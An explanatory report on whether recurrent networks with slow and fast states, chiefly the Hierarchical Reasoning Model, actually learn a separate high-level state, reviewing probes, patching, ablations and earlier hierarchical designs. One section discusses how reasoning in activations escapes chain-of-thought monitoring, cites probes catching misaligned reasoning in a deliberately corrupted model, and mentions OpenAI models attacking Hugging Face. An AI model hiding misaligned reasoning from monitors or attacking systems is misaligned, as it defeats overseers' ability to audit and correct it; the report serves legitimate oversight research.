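# Whether trained networks develop a separate high-level state, and how probes and ablations test it

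## What does it mean for a network to have a separate high-level state?

A high-level state is a set of numbers inside a neural network that holds an overall plan or a partial solution, rather than the details of the next small step. Some researchers build networks with a slow part meant to hold this state and plan, and a fast part meant to work out the details. The best-studied case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from Wang, Li and colleagues in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). They describe one half as responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and the other as handling "rapid, detailed computations".

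The label "high-level" describes what the designers intended. Training pushes a network towards correct answers, which it may reach by dividing the work differently, or hardly dividing it at all. As Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) point out in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, the idea that HRM's high-level state corresponds to global planning is a hypothesis, and the label is not enough to establish it.

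### A maze solver with two states

A maze-solving network takes as input a grid of cells with walls, a start and a goal, and outputs the same grid with a path marked on it. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed. The network also computes other numbers, called activations, afresh for each maze. In the simplest designs, it computes them in one pass from input to output. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, starting each pass from activations left by the previous one. These carried-over activations are the network's state. In HRM, the state is a list of 512 numbers for each cell of the grid.

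The solver could have two states, a fast one that changes at every pass and a slow one that changes only at every fourth. A designer might hope that the slow state will come to hold the route ("round the north side, then down to the goal") while the fast state holds the next move or the corridor the solver is examining. After some rounds, an output layer turns the slow state into a marked path.

A module, which is easily confused with a state, is a block of weights that performs one kind of update. HRM has a separate module for each of its two states. The Tiny Recursive Model, a successor from the same year, also has two states but updates both with a single module, so any difference between them must come from the context in which the module runs and from what the states already contain. A network can also be recurrent without having levels. The language model Huginn, which Lu and colleagues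 (2025) examined in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, reuses the same layers to do more computation per word.

### Probes, patches and two kinds of ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. For the maze solver, the variable might be whether the route passes through a given cell. A high score shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not whether the network uses it. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson to a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed but very little about what makes it move.

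Researchers find out what a state does by changing it. In a state ablation, they overwrite a trained network's state, usually with zeros, and let the run continue. In activation patching, they replace activations with ones the same network produced on another input, or add noise to the existing ones, and measure what changes. If a maze-solving network is given the state from a different maze and starts to draw that maze's route, the state contained route information that the rest of the network uses.

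"Ablation" has a second meaning in this literature. In an architecture ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the design, retrain the network from scratch, and compare the scores. This tests whether training needs that part to produce a good network, whereas a state ablation tests whether a particular trained network depends on it. The two results can differ, as they do for HRM.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM on hard Sudoku puzzles with several networks built on the Transformer, the standard architecture of language models. A recurrent Transformer with only one state solved 51.4% of the test puzzles at its best checkpoint, slightly more than HRM. They used the released version of HRM and trained the other networks under broadly matched settings, so a small gap in either direction means little. By that comparison, the second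 level is unnecessary. Yet when they zeroed HRM's high-level state throughout a run, the share of correctly filled cells fell by 19.3 percentage points, and zeroing the low-level state throughout lowered it by the same amount. Both results can hold because a network trained with two states can come to depend on both, even if another network can be trained to do the task about as well with one.

### Four claims that often run together

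Someone who says that a network "has a separate high-level state" may mean any of these:

1. The network keeps two states in separate places.
2. The two states hold different information.
3. The two states play different causal roles, so that interfering with one has different consequences from interfering with the other.
4. The evidence picks out the variable that a state holds, the route for instance, and excludes the rival descriptions.

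HRM stores its high-level state separately by construction, which anyone can verify by reading the code. The other claims are about what training has produced. In this report, a state is separable if the second or third claim is true of it, and identifiable if the fourth is.

**Separate places, much the same information.** Béna and Goodman built a toy network to see whether keeping two parts apart is enough to make them specialise. It had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit, and the task required it to recognise that digit while taking account of whether the other was odd or even. In principle the modules needed to exchange a single bit. The experimenters varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the modules that were active, which fixes a standard measure of structural modularity:

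*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

*Q* reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections are left between the modules. Even when *Q* was above 0.4, with fewer than one in nine of the possible connections present, the modules specialised only weakly on all three of Béna and Goodman's measures, which included a probe for the digits and the ablation of one module. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. The modules also specialised more readily when they were small and when the two digits varied independently.

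This is a tiny network on an artificial task, so its thresholds shouldn't be assumed to hold for anything larger. But it shows that we can't presume separate parts will acquire separate contents. HRM is far from the sparse end of that scale, since each of its updates takes in the whole of the other state. The probes that Rodrigues and Kang trained on its two states also returned nearly identical scores. On Sudoku, a probe for whether a cell breaks the row rule was right 88.3% of the time on the high-level state and 88.2% on the low-level state. A probe for whether the cell's digit was correct scored 82.5% on the high-level state and 83.3% on the low-level state. These scores mean that separate storage has not produced an obvious division of information, although the states could still differ in something that nobody probed for.

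Two kinds of information can be separable even if they share every neuron. Suppose *r* stands for the route (north or south) and *m* for the next move (left or right). One neuron's activation is *r* + *m* and another's is *r* − *m*. Each neuron mixes *r* and *m*, but half the sum of the two activations is *r* and half the difference is *m*. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), functions may be organised this way, as modules "rotated off the coordinate axes", and ablation is the way to tell real modules from statistical artefacts. So a network with only one stored state may still contain a high-level state that its wiring diagram does not show.

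Two states can hold different information and still play the same role. In the maze solver, for example, both states might hold a copy of the route, and the output layer might average the two copies. The slow state might also hold a count of the dead ends found, which no later step uses. A probe for this count would succeed on the slow state and fail on the fast one, because their contents differ. But erasing either state would harm the answer to the same extent.

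This kind of unused information is a concern in practice. After training their probes on HRM, Rodrigues and Kang deleted from its states the direction each probe had used to read its variable. This changed the answers about as much as deleting random directions did.

Two states can also have different roles when probes find little difference in their content. On mazes, a probe could tell from either HRM state whether the network had found a valid path, with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level one. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from another maze at the fifth of the sixteen steps or later, the rate of valid paths dropped by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state in the same way had little effect until the last step, when it lowered the rate by 26 points. The two states clearly have different roles here, but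 the roles hardly match their names, since the route in progress appears to depend on the low-level state, which was meant for details.

How different the roles must be is a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) follows neuroscience in saying that a system shows functional specialization if a function consistently draws on only one component of it, and that the system is modular if this specialization is very pronounced.

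**A state can have a distinct role without having a unique description.** Suppose patching has shown that the solver's slow state determines the path it draws. The state might hold the route, or it might equally hold a table of the number of steps from each cell to the goal. The solver could follow a route from such a table by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring cell with a smaller number. In either case, a probe for the route could succeed, and a state transplanted from another maze would make the solver draw a wrong path.

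A further test could show whether the slow state holds a table of distances or a stored route. If the experimenter moves the starting point in the middle of a run and leaves the slow state alone, a table of distances still leads to the goal, but a stored route helps only from cells along that route. Identifying what a state represents means ruling out alternatives in this way until one description is left. Descriptions count as the same if they differ only by harmless changes, such as doubling every number in the state and halving the weights that read it. Researchers have not yet identified HRM's states in this sense. Interfering with a whole state has large effects, but Rodrigues and Kang found no compact set of features within the states that accounts for those effects.

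### What an overseer could read

Most large language models do their harder reasoning in writing, as a chain of thought that people or other programs can inspect before the model acts. Wang and colleagues call this method "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution" because it needs a great deal of training data, it is slow, and one misstep can derail the whole chain. HRM instead reasons in its activations, without producing text. Rodrigues and Kang observe that this property makes such models appealing but also removes their most accessible audit trail.

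*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) proposes opaque serial depth as a measure of how much reasoning a model can do without exposing it. The measure is roughly the length of the longest path through the model's computation that never passes through anything a person can interpret. In an ordinary Transformer that writes out its reasoning, each written word interrupts the path, so the depth grows only with the number of layers (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). A state carried from one step to the next lets the path continue without interruption. HRM performs up to 96 updates in sequence, each through four layers. One can decode a provisional answer along the way, but no step has to pass through it.

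The concern now extends to commercial systems. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of its Astra model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, said the computation's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent. One of them, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, noted that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

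When a network reasons without producing text, an overseer has only its activations to examine. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes training probes on the activations and trying to translate them back into words. It cites a case in which probes detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately corrupted model whose output looked fine. A state known to hold the plan would make such monitoring far easier, but separate storage alone would not be enough. Suppose an overseer wants to stop the maze solver before it enters a forbidden cell, and trains a probe to read the route from the slow state. If the solver works as HRM does on mazes, the probe may read the route accurately even though the slow state has little influence on the path until the final step. If the state holds distances instead, the probe may have learned to read the route only for the starting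 points in its training data, and may fail without warning on a new one.

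## What did earlier networks built with levels learn?

Researchers were building slow and fast parts into networks long before HRM. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) credits work from the 1990s with the observation that abstract features of a sequence tend to change slowly and details quickly. In a conversation, for example, the topic changes more slowly than the words, which change more slowly than the syllables. A part of a network that can change only slowly should therefore end up holding the abstract features.

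A network has structural modularity if its wiring or update schedule keeps its parts separate, and functional modularity if those parts do different jobs. Designers can build the structure directly, but the division of jobs has to come from training. Each design below relies on the expectation that structural modularity will lead to functional modularity.

### A robot whose slow neurons sequenced its movements

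The best support for the assumption came from a robot experiment. Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, trained a network of 180 neurons to move the arms of a small humanoid robot. An experimenter guided the robot's hands through five behaviours, such as moving a cube up and down three times, moving it left and right three times, or clapping. At each time step, the network predicted the next joint angles and the cube's next position in the robot's view, and the robot moved its arms to the predicted angles.

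Besides 100 neurons for input and output, the network had 60 fast neurons and 20 slow ones. All of them followed the same rule:

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −*u* + weighted input

Here *u* is a neuron's internal potential and *τ* is its time constant, which was 5 for the fast neurons and 70 for the slow ones. In one time step, a fast neuron's potential moves a fifth of the way towards its current input, and a slow neuron's moves a seventieth. Yamashita and Tani expected the fast neurons to hold reusable pieces of movement, which they called primitives, and the slow neurons to hold the order of the pieces.

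The recorded activity was consistent with this. While the robot repeated a movement, the activity of the fast neurons followed a cycle that shifted with the cube's position. The activity of the slow neurons changed gradually and was almost the same wherever the cube stood.

Yamashita and Tani then tested the roles of the fast and slow neurons by retraining only the slow neurons' connections on two new sequences. In one, the robot had to move the cube up and down and then left and right. It performed both sequences perfectly, and the fast neurons' activity during each movement was nearly the same as before. This is good evidence that the fast neurons already held whole movements, which the slow neurons could put in a new order.

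They also ran an architecture ablation, retraining the network with a shorter time constant for the slow neurons. Errors were significantly larger when this time constant was equal to that of the fast neurons or only twice as long. The difference was greater on the new sequences than on the original behaviours.

Yamashita and Tani acknowledge that two other features of their design may have helped. They gave the slow neurons a different initial state for each behaviour, so these neurons held information about the goal from the start. They also did not connect the slow neurons directly to the input or output. Performance still fell when the timescales were equal and both features stayed in place, so these features alone can't account for the result. But we can't tell from the experiment whether a difference in speed would have been enough without them.

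Robot researchers later added another level. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* interprets the middle and higher levels of its network as combining stored movement patterns into actions, and actions into sequences.

### Clocks set in advance

In *A Clockwork RNN* (2014), Koutník, Greff and colleagues imposed the timescales more rigidly. They divided the state of a recurrent network into modules and gave each module a clock period, usually 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A module computes new activations only when the step number is a multiple of its period, and otherwise keeps its old ones. At step 6, for example, only the modules with periods 1 and 2 update. Connections between modules run only from slower to faster ones. The slow modules should therefore retain long-term information undisturbed, while the fast modules process local detail with the slow ones as context.

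One test was to recognise 25 spoken words, many of which differed only in their beginnings, such as "making" and "walking". The largest clockwork network got 16.8% of them wrong on average over 100 training runs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) with about the same number of weights got 34.2% wrong. LSTMs are a widely used recurrent design with learned gates that control what each memory cell keeps or erases. So the clocks helped on this task, plausibly by improving long-term memory. But error rates don't show what each module held, so this result doesn't test whether the modules divided the work as intended.

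Fixed clocks also suit some data better than others. Words vary in length, as Chung and colleagues point out, so a module that updates every eight letters will often update in the middle of a word. They tested how well networks predicted the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured the results in bits per character, where lower is better. Their clockwork network scored 1.40 and their LSTM 1.29.

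In a robot-control task where the hidden situation changed at irregular times, a clockwork network made reasonable predictions on ordinary test data but poor ones on a set designed to test generalisation. According to *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), it had overfitted to the timing of the actions in its training data, more drastically than the other recurrent networks had. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) nevertheless revives the idea in puzzle solvers, giving the channels of a single state fixed rates from fast to slow.

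### Boundaries learned from text

Chung and colleagues wanted a network to learn its own schedule. Their hierarchical multiscale LSTM has three layers and reads text one character at a time. They hoped that the lower layer would deal with units such as words, and the upper layers with longer units such as phrases. The lower two layers each have a boundary detector, which outputs 1 when a unit seems to have ended and 0 otherwise. At each step, a layer does one of three things:

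- If it detected a boundary of its own at the previous step, it passes its state upwards and starts afresh (FLUSH).
- If it did not, but the layer below has just detected one, it combines the new information from below with its existing state (UPDATE).
- If neither has happened, it keeps its state exactly as it was (COPY).

The network was trained only to predict the next character and was given no information about where words or phrases ended. In the passages that Chung and colleagues display, the lower layer's boundaries still tended to fall at spaces, and sometimes at sensible points within a word, as after "tele" in "telephone". Over one stretch of 270 characters, the three layers, from lowest to highest, updated 270, 56 and 9 times. These falling counts are weak evidence of what the network learned, weaker than the placement of the boundaries, because the design itself makes higher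 layers update less often.

Kádár, Côté and colleagues (2018) re-examined this result in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* and could not reproduce the word-like boundaries. They obtained the original code and added details that were in the published description but missing from the code. Their model came close to the published score on the Penn Treebank, with 1.27 bits per character against 1.25, but was further off on Text8, a larger collection, with 1.36 against 1.29.

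Kádár and colleagues also varied the slope of the function that turns a boundary detector's signal into a yes or no. With a slope of 0.5, the lower detector found a boundary at 42% of characters and the upper one at 9%. With a slope of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 21%. Both networks predicted text equally well, at 1.27 bits per character, so good prediction evidently did not depend on one particular hierarchy. Overall, the researchers found no relationship between a network's performance and how it divided the text.

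Simplifying the output layer of both networks also removed much of the hierarchical network's advantage over an ordinary LSTM, with the hierarchical network at 1.25 bits per character and the LSTM at 1.26. In another variant, a simpler kind of recurrence replaced the LSTM updates. The lower detector then almost never fired, the upper one fired at almost every character, and the score worsened to 1.40. The network still had its levels, but training had not produced the intended relation between them.

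### Ordered neurons and a biased parser

Linguists describe a sentence's structure as a tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Shen, Tan and colleagues tried to build this nesting into an LSTM's memory in *Ordered Neurons* (2018). They ranked the neurons within each layer and made the network erase the contents of low-ranking neurons before those of high-ranking ones. High-ranking neurons should then keep information about a whole sentence or a long clause, while low-ranking neurons keep information about the current short phrase.

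The mechanism is a gate whose values rise along the ranking, where 0 means "erase" and 1 means "keep". The network computes the probability that erasing stops at each position, then adds these probabilities up from the lowest rank. For four neurons with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the gate values are 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the lowest-ranking neuron loses most of its content and the highest-ranking one loses none.

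The end of a long phrase should cause the network to erase many neurons at once. Shen and colleagues used this to extract a tree from a network trained only to predict the next word. For each word, they estimated how many neurons the network had erased. A parsing program then cut the sentence at the word with the highest estimate and repeated this within each piece.

They compared the results with experts' trees using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of the experts' phrases that were found. The middle of the three layers scored 47.7, the top 36.6 and the bottom 20.0. The table compares the best score with those of simple baselines, two models that build trees explicitly, and an ordinary LSTM.

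| Source of the trees | F1 on Wall Street Journal sentences |
|---|---|
| Always left-branching | 9.0 |
| RL-SPINN (builds trees explicitly) | 13.2 |
| Random trees | 18.4 |
| ST-Gumbel (builds trees explicitly) | 19.0 |
| Always right-branching | 39.8 |
| Ordinary LSTM, same parser | 47.0 |
| Ordered-neuron LSTM, middle layer | 47.7 |

A right-branching tree repeatedly splits off the first word and groups everything after it. Much of English has roughly this shape, so a program that gives every sentence a right-branching tree scores 39.8 without using a network.

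The score for the ordinary LSTM comes from *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019). The LSTM's neurons have no ranking, so Dyer and colleagues added up its gate values to estimate how much it forgot at each word, and gave these estimates to the same parser. The resulting score was within a point of the ordered network's. On sentences of up to ten words, the ordered network scored 65.1 and the ordinary LSTM 60.1, so the ranking may have helped a little there, but most of the apparent syntax was present without it.

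Dyer and colleagues also found that the parser cannot produce every tree. It cuts a sentence before its highest-scoring word, then immediately splits that word from the rest of the right-hand piece. If it cuts "some trees grow branches leftwards" before "grow", the correct tree for the right-hand piece joins "grow branches" first and then adds "leftwards", but the parser always leaves "grow" on its own and joins "branches leftwards". The share of possible trees it can produce shrinks towards zero as sentences get longer.

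The trees that remain tend to branch to the right, as English does. With random scores in place of a network's, this bias adds only 1.6 points of F1, so it can't explain an F1 of 47 by itself. But when Dyer and colleagues applied a mirror-image parser, biased to the left, to the same activations, the ordinary LSTM's F1 fell from 47.0 to 33.8. Someone who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge how much syntax the network had learned.

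*On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a strong bias toward right-branching trees in one parsing procedure and almost none in two others. With a neutral procedure, the small biases that remained seem to come from the language models, and they went in opposite directions for an LSTM and for GPT-2.

### Trees that the network builds itself

A network that chooses its own tree and combines the words in the order the tree gives does not need a parser. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2018), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, retrained two such designs, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel. Both learned their trees from a task about meaning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, without seeing any trees made by experts.

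As the table shows, ST-Gumbel's trees matched the experts' trees barely better than random trees did, and RL-SPINN's matched them less well. The scores for these two models cover the whole Wall Street Journal collection, while the others cover only its test portion. Kádár and colleagues, summarising the study, add that ST-Gumbel's trees from different training runs agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance, and that RL-SPINN's trees depended on how the experimenters tuned the model.

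Yet ST-Gumbel classified sentences better than conventional models that used trees from a parser. It did use its hierarchy, since every calculation followed the tree it produced. But its trees didn't match the ones linguists would draw, and they changed from run to run. A hierarchy can therefore be useful to a network even if an observer couldn't predict its contents from the design.

### Why an upper level can be redundant

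Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, gave a mathematical reason why training may not produce abstract content in an upper level. They considered models that generate data such as images in stages. The model draws a random value for an upper variable *z*₂, uses it to draw a lower variable *z*₁, and uses *z*₁ to draw the image *x*. A designer might hope that *z*₂ will represent the kind of object and *z*₁ its details. A second network, the encoder, estimates *z*₁ and *z*₂ from an image and is trained together with the generating model.

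Suppose that training succeeds perfectly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The generator produces images with the same distribution as the real data, and the encoder's estimates of *z*₁ and *z*₂ match the generator's own probabilities.
2. The generator and the encoder therefore agree on how images and values of *z*₁ occur together, whatever *z*₂ may be.
3. Take any image, draw a *z*₁ for it with the encoder, draw a new image from that *z*₁ with the generator's last stage, and keep repeating these two steps. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard method that draws each of two variables in turn given the other. As long as the process can reach every kind of image, its images settle into the distribution of the real data.
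4. The process never uses *z*₂, so the lowest level is enough to reproduce the data distribution.

The upper variable still lets the model generate an image in one pass without a starting image. But a model can reach the best possible training score without storing anything abstract in that variable. This is also true with more levels, because the same argument applies to everything above *z*₁.

HRM's output layer reads the answer from the high-level state, so the answer can't bypass that state as it can bypass *z*₂ here. But the presence of the answer in the high-level state doesn't mean that the planning happened there.

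### Where hierarchical agents get their advantage

A hierarchy can also improve performance for reasons unrelated to planning. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper policy sets a goal every few steps, and a lower policy chooses actions to reach it. The usual explanations for the method's success are that the upper policy can reason over longer periods and that goals are easier to learn about than individual actions.

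In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations separately on simulated movement, navigation and object-handling tasks. They attributed most of the benefit to better exploration. An agent that pursues one goal for several steps travels further than one that adds new random variation to every action, so it encounters more varied situations.

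They then gave agents without a hierarchy simpler ways of exploring, such as switching between several policies at intervals during training. These agents performed about as well as the hierarchical ones. So if an agent does worse in an architecture ablation, where researchers remove its upper level and retrain it, the upper level may have supplied better training experience rather than better plans. A state ablation would be a better test of whether the trained upper level contributes plans.

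### How separate must modules be before they specialise?

Yamashita and Tani's slow neurons had no direct connection to input or output, which may have helped them succeed. Béna and Goodman's two-module network, introduced above, allows a more exact test because the experimenters could set the number of connections between the modules. The modules specialised only weakly even when just 70 or so of the 625 possible connections remained in each direction (*Q* = 0.4), and specialised strongly only when almost none remained.

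They measured functional modularity in three ways, each time comparing how a module relates to its own digit with how it relates to the other module's digit. They trained probes to read each digit from a module's state, ablated the module to see which digit the network then failed on, and measured how similar the module's activity was across inputs that shared a digit.

Specialisation also changed during a single run, and it depended on when the modules could communicate and how much information they could exchange. A module may hold mostly its own digit at first and information about both digits a few steps later, so a measurement at the final step can miss earlier specialisation. In a network such as HRM, whose two states exchange information at every update, researchers therefore need to test the states at many points during a run.

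## How does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model keep two states, and what did its authors measure?

HRM has 27 million weights, which is small for a modern network. Its two modules are four-layer Transformers with the same architecture but different weights, so the architecture doesn't make either one better suited to planning.

### The update rules and the schedule

Let *x* be the puzzle, encoded in the same format as the states. The high-level state is z_H and the low-level state is z_L. The low-level module f_L and the high-level module f_H follow these rules:

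z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + *x*)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the state on the left. HRM updates the low-level state *T* times while z_H stays fixed, then updates z_H once. These updates make up a cycle, and *N* cycles make up a segment. In the standard settings, *N* and *T* are both 2.

The high-level module never receives the puzzle directly, so anything z_H holds about a particular puzzle has come through z_L. The output layer reads only z_H. Unlike the slow neurons in Yamashita and Tani's robot network, HRM's slow state feeds the output layer directly, so it is an obvious place to store the answer, whether or not it also stores a plan.

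z_L updates only twice as often as z_H. A twofold difference worked poorly in the robot experiment, although the two networks are too different for that result to apply directly. z_H is slow only in that it updates less often, since the design doesn't limit how far it can move in one update.

### One segment, step by step

At the start of a run, both states hold fixed random values that are the same for every puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, the paper that introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, sets out HRM's standard segment line by line. On a Sudoku it goes like this:

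1. f_L updates z_L, using the puzzle and the starting values of both states.
2. f_L updates z_L again, with z_H unchanged.
3. f_H updates z_H from the new z_L. Information about the puzzle reaches z_H for the first time.
4. f_L updates z_L, using the new z_H.
5. f_L updates z_L once more.
6. f_H updates z_H, and the output layer turns the result into a digit for each cell.

The next segment starts from the final states of this one, and a run has at most 16 segments. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an independent analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind that puzzle benchmark, calls this repetition the "outer loop". Every segment ends with a complete answer, so a run looks like a series of drafts. The network could be planning internally, but the schedule does not require it to.

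### What training rewards in each state

The training program compares the network's answer with the correct solution after every segment. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct digit in each cell. The program adjusts the weights, then passes both states to the next segment as plain numbers, with no link to the calculations that produced them. Wang and colleagues call this procedure deep supervision. It rewards a z_H that gives the best possible answer at the end of every segment, including the first.

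HRM also learns when to stop. A small extra layer computes two values from z_H, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values at the next segment, or just the halting value once the run has reached its limit. This is Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of a choice from the value of what follows it. A training run stops when halting has the higher value, although the program sometimes randomly sets a higher minimum number of segments. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, training used fewer than two segments per Sudoku on average, while testing uses all 16. Training therefore also pushes z_H to hold information about whether the current answer is correct.

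Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Calculating it exactly requires working backwards through every update and storing all the intermediate states. Wang and colleagues go back through only the last two updates, steps 5 and 6 above, and treat everything earlier as constant.

Their justification assumes that the states have settled at a fixed point, where another update would leave them unchanged. Suppose that *F* is the combined update, θ stands for the weights, and *z*\* is a state for which *F*(*z*\*) = *z*\*. Calculus then gives the exact gradient:

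d*z*\*/dθ = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ ∂*F*/∂θ

*I* is the identity matrix, and *J* describes how a small change in the state before an update changes the state after it. The inverse of *I* − *J* equals *I* + *J* + *J*² + …, as long as the terms shrink quickly enough. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, *I*.

If the state is a single number and *F*(*z*) = 0.5*z* + θ, the state settles at 2θ, so raising θ raises the settled state by twice as much. The one-step gradient is 1 instead of 2, so its direction is right but its size is half what it should be. If the coefficient is 0.9, the correct gradient is 10, but the one-step gradient is still 1. When the state contains many numbers, the one-step gradient can also have the wrong direction.

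HRM probably does not reach a fixed point in practice. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that Wang and colleagues illustrated convergence with seven cycles of seven steps instead of the usual two cycles of two steps, and that even then z_H still changed clearly at every step. Ren and Liu (2026) also found that HRM violates the fixed-point assumption in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*.

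Because of this shortcut, training does not directly reward f_H for producing a z_H that guides the low-level module, f_L. The gradient runs from the answer to the last z_H update, then to the last z_L update, and stops there. The z_H that f_L used in step 5 came from step 3, which the gradient doesn't reach. So training adjusts f_H only to produce a state from which the output layers can compute a good answer and good halting values, not according to how much its output helped f_L. Guidance may still arise, because f_L can learn to use whatever information z_H contains.

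### A difference in dimension

Wang and colleagues' main evidence for a learned hierarchy is that the two states vary in different numbers of dimensions. They take the idea from neuroscience, where researchers have linked a brain region's ability to handle varied tasks to the dimensionality of its activity. Lorenzo Posani and colleagues found that dimensionality in mouse cortex tends to rise from sensory areas to higher, associative ones, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

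The measure is the participation ratio. The researchers record a state many times and compute its covariance matrix, which describes how its numbers vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The state varies in three directions, but the ratio is below 3 because one direction accounts for most of the variance. Three equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of exactly 3.

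Wang and colleagues trained HRM on their full set of about 3.8 million Sudokus and recorded its states while it solved 100 different puzzles. They made the same recordings from an untrained copy with random weights.

| Network | PR of z_H | PR of z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 89.95 | 30.22 |
| Untrained | 40.75 | 42.09 |

When the researchers increased the number of puzzles from 10 to 100, the trained network's value for z_H also grew, while its value for z_L stayed about the same. Neither value grew in the untrained network. Wang and colleagues compare the trained network's ratio of 2.98 between the two states with a ratio of about 2.25 in mouse cortex, and describe the hierarchy as an emergent property of training.

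### What the untrained network rules out

The untrained copy has the same modules and schedule, but its two states have almost the same dimensionality, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference in the trained model. Training raised the dimensionality of z_H and lowered that of z_L.

But training also makes z_H hold the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that z_H "is simply the current (embedded) solution" and that z_L is the working material used to improve it, an interpretation that needs no hierarchy. Different Sudokus have different solutions, so a state that stores solutions has to vary in many ways from one puzzle to the next. z_L doesn't have to vary this way, and neither does either state of an untrained network. A gap between the two states could therefore appear only after training, whether z_H plans or just stores answers.

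Wang and colleagues do not specify whether each recording was the state of the whole grid or of a single cell, and whether the answers alone could account for a value near 90 depends on this. If each recording covered the whole grid, 100 different solutions can vary in up to 99 dimensions, which is enough. If it covered a single cell, the nine possible digits span at most eight dimensions, so most of the variation must come from something else, such as the cell's position or the digits still under consideration.

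Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with an architecture ablation, retraining HRM on the same schedule but with the output layer reading from z_L. If the higher dimensionality moved to z_L, it would be tied to producing the answer. If it stayed with z_H, it would have more to do with the slow updates.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference in dimensionality may help to explain HRM's success on long, complex tasks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models: Perspectives and Misconceptions* (2025) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this: a version with a single eight-layer module and no separate z_H performed about as well as the original. Glass and colleagues argue that a slow state might help the Tiny Recursive Model for a different reason, because its delayed updates act as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting its training puzzles too closely.

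### How the number of puzzles affects the result

The participation ratio also depends on how much data goes into it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, under fairly simple conditions, the measured value follows this rule:

1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true

*P* is the number of independent inputs and *Q* the number of neurons sampled. The experimenter can record every neuron in an artificial network, so only the inputs are a sample and the 1/*Q* term drops out. A state with a true value of 30 would measure about 23 with 100 inputs and 29 with 1,000. A state with a true value of 500 would measure about 83 with 100 inputs and 333 with 1,000. With more inputs, the measured value keeps growing for the higher-dimensional state after it has leveled off for the lower-dimensional one.

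Wang and colleagues found that the measured dimensionality of z_H, the high-level state, grew as they added puzzles to the analysis. They interpret this growth as "an adaptive expansion of its representational capacity". But the network had already finished training, so analysing more of its runs could not have changed its capacity. A state with high, constant dimensionality would produce the same curve.

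The value of 89.95 may be close to a ceiling, because with 100 independent inputs the measured value can't go above about 100, however high the true value is. Wang and colleagues must have used several recordings per puzzle, because the value for z_L was near 30 with ten puzzles, and ten recordings can't give a value above nine. They don't report how many they used, and repeated recordings from one run are far from independent. In puzzles that HRM solved, Rodrigues and Kang found that z_H settled until its average over the cells barely changed between segments. The cosine similarity between these averages was above 0.999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, so later recordings from such a run add little new information.

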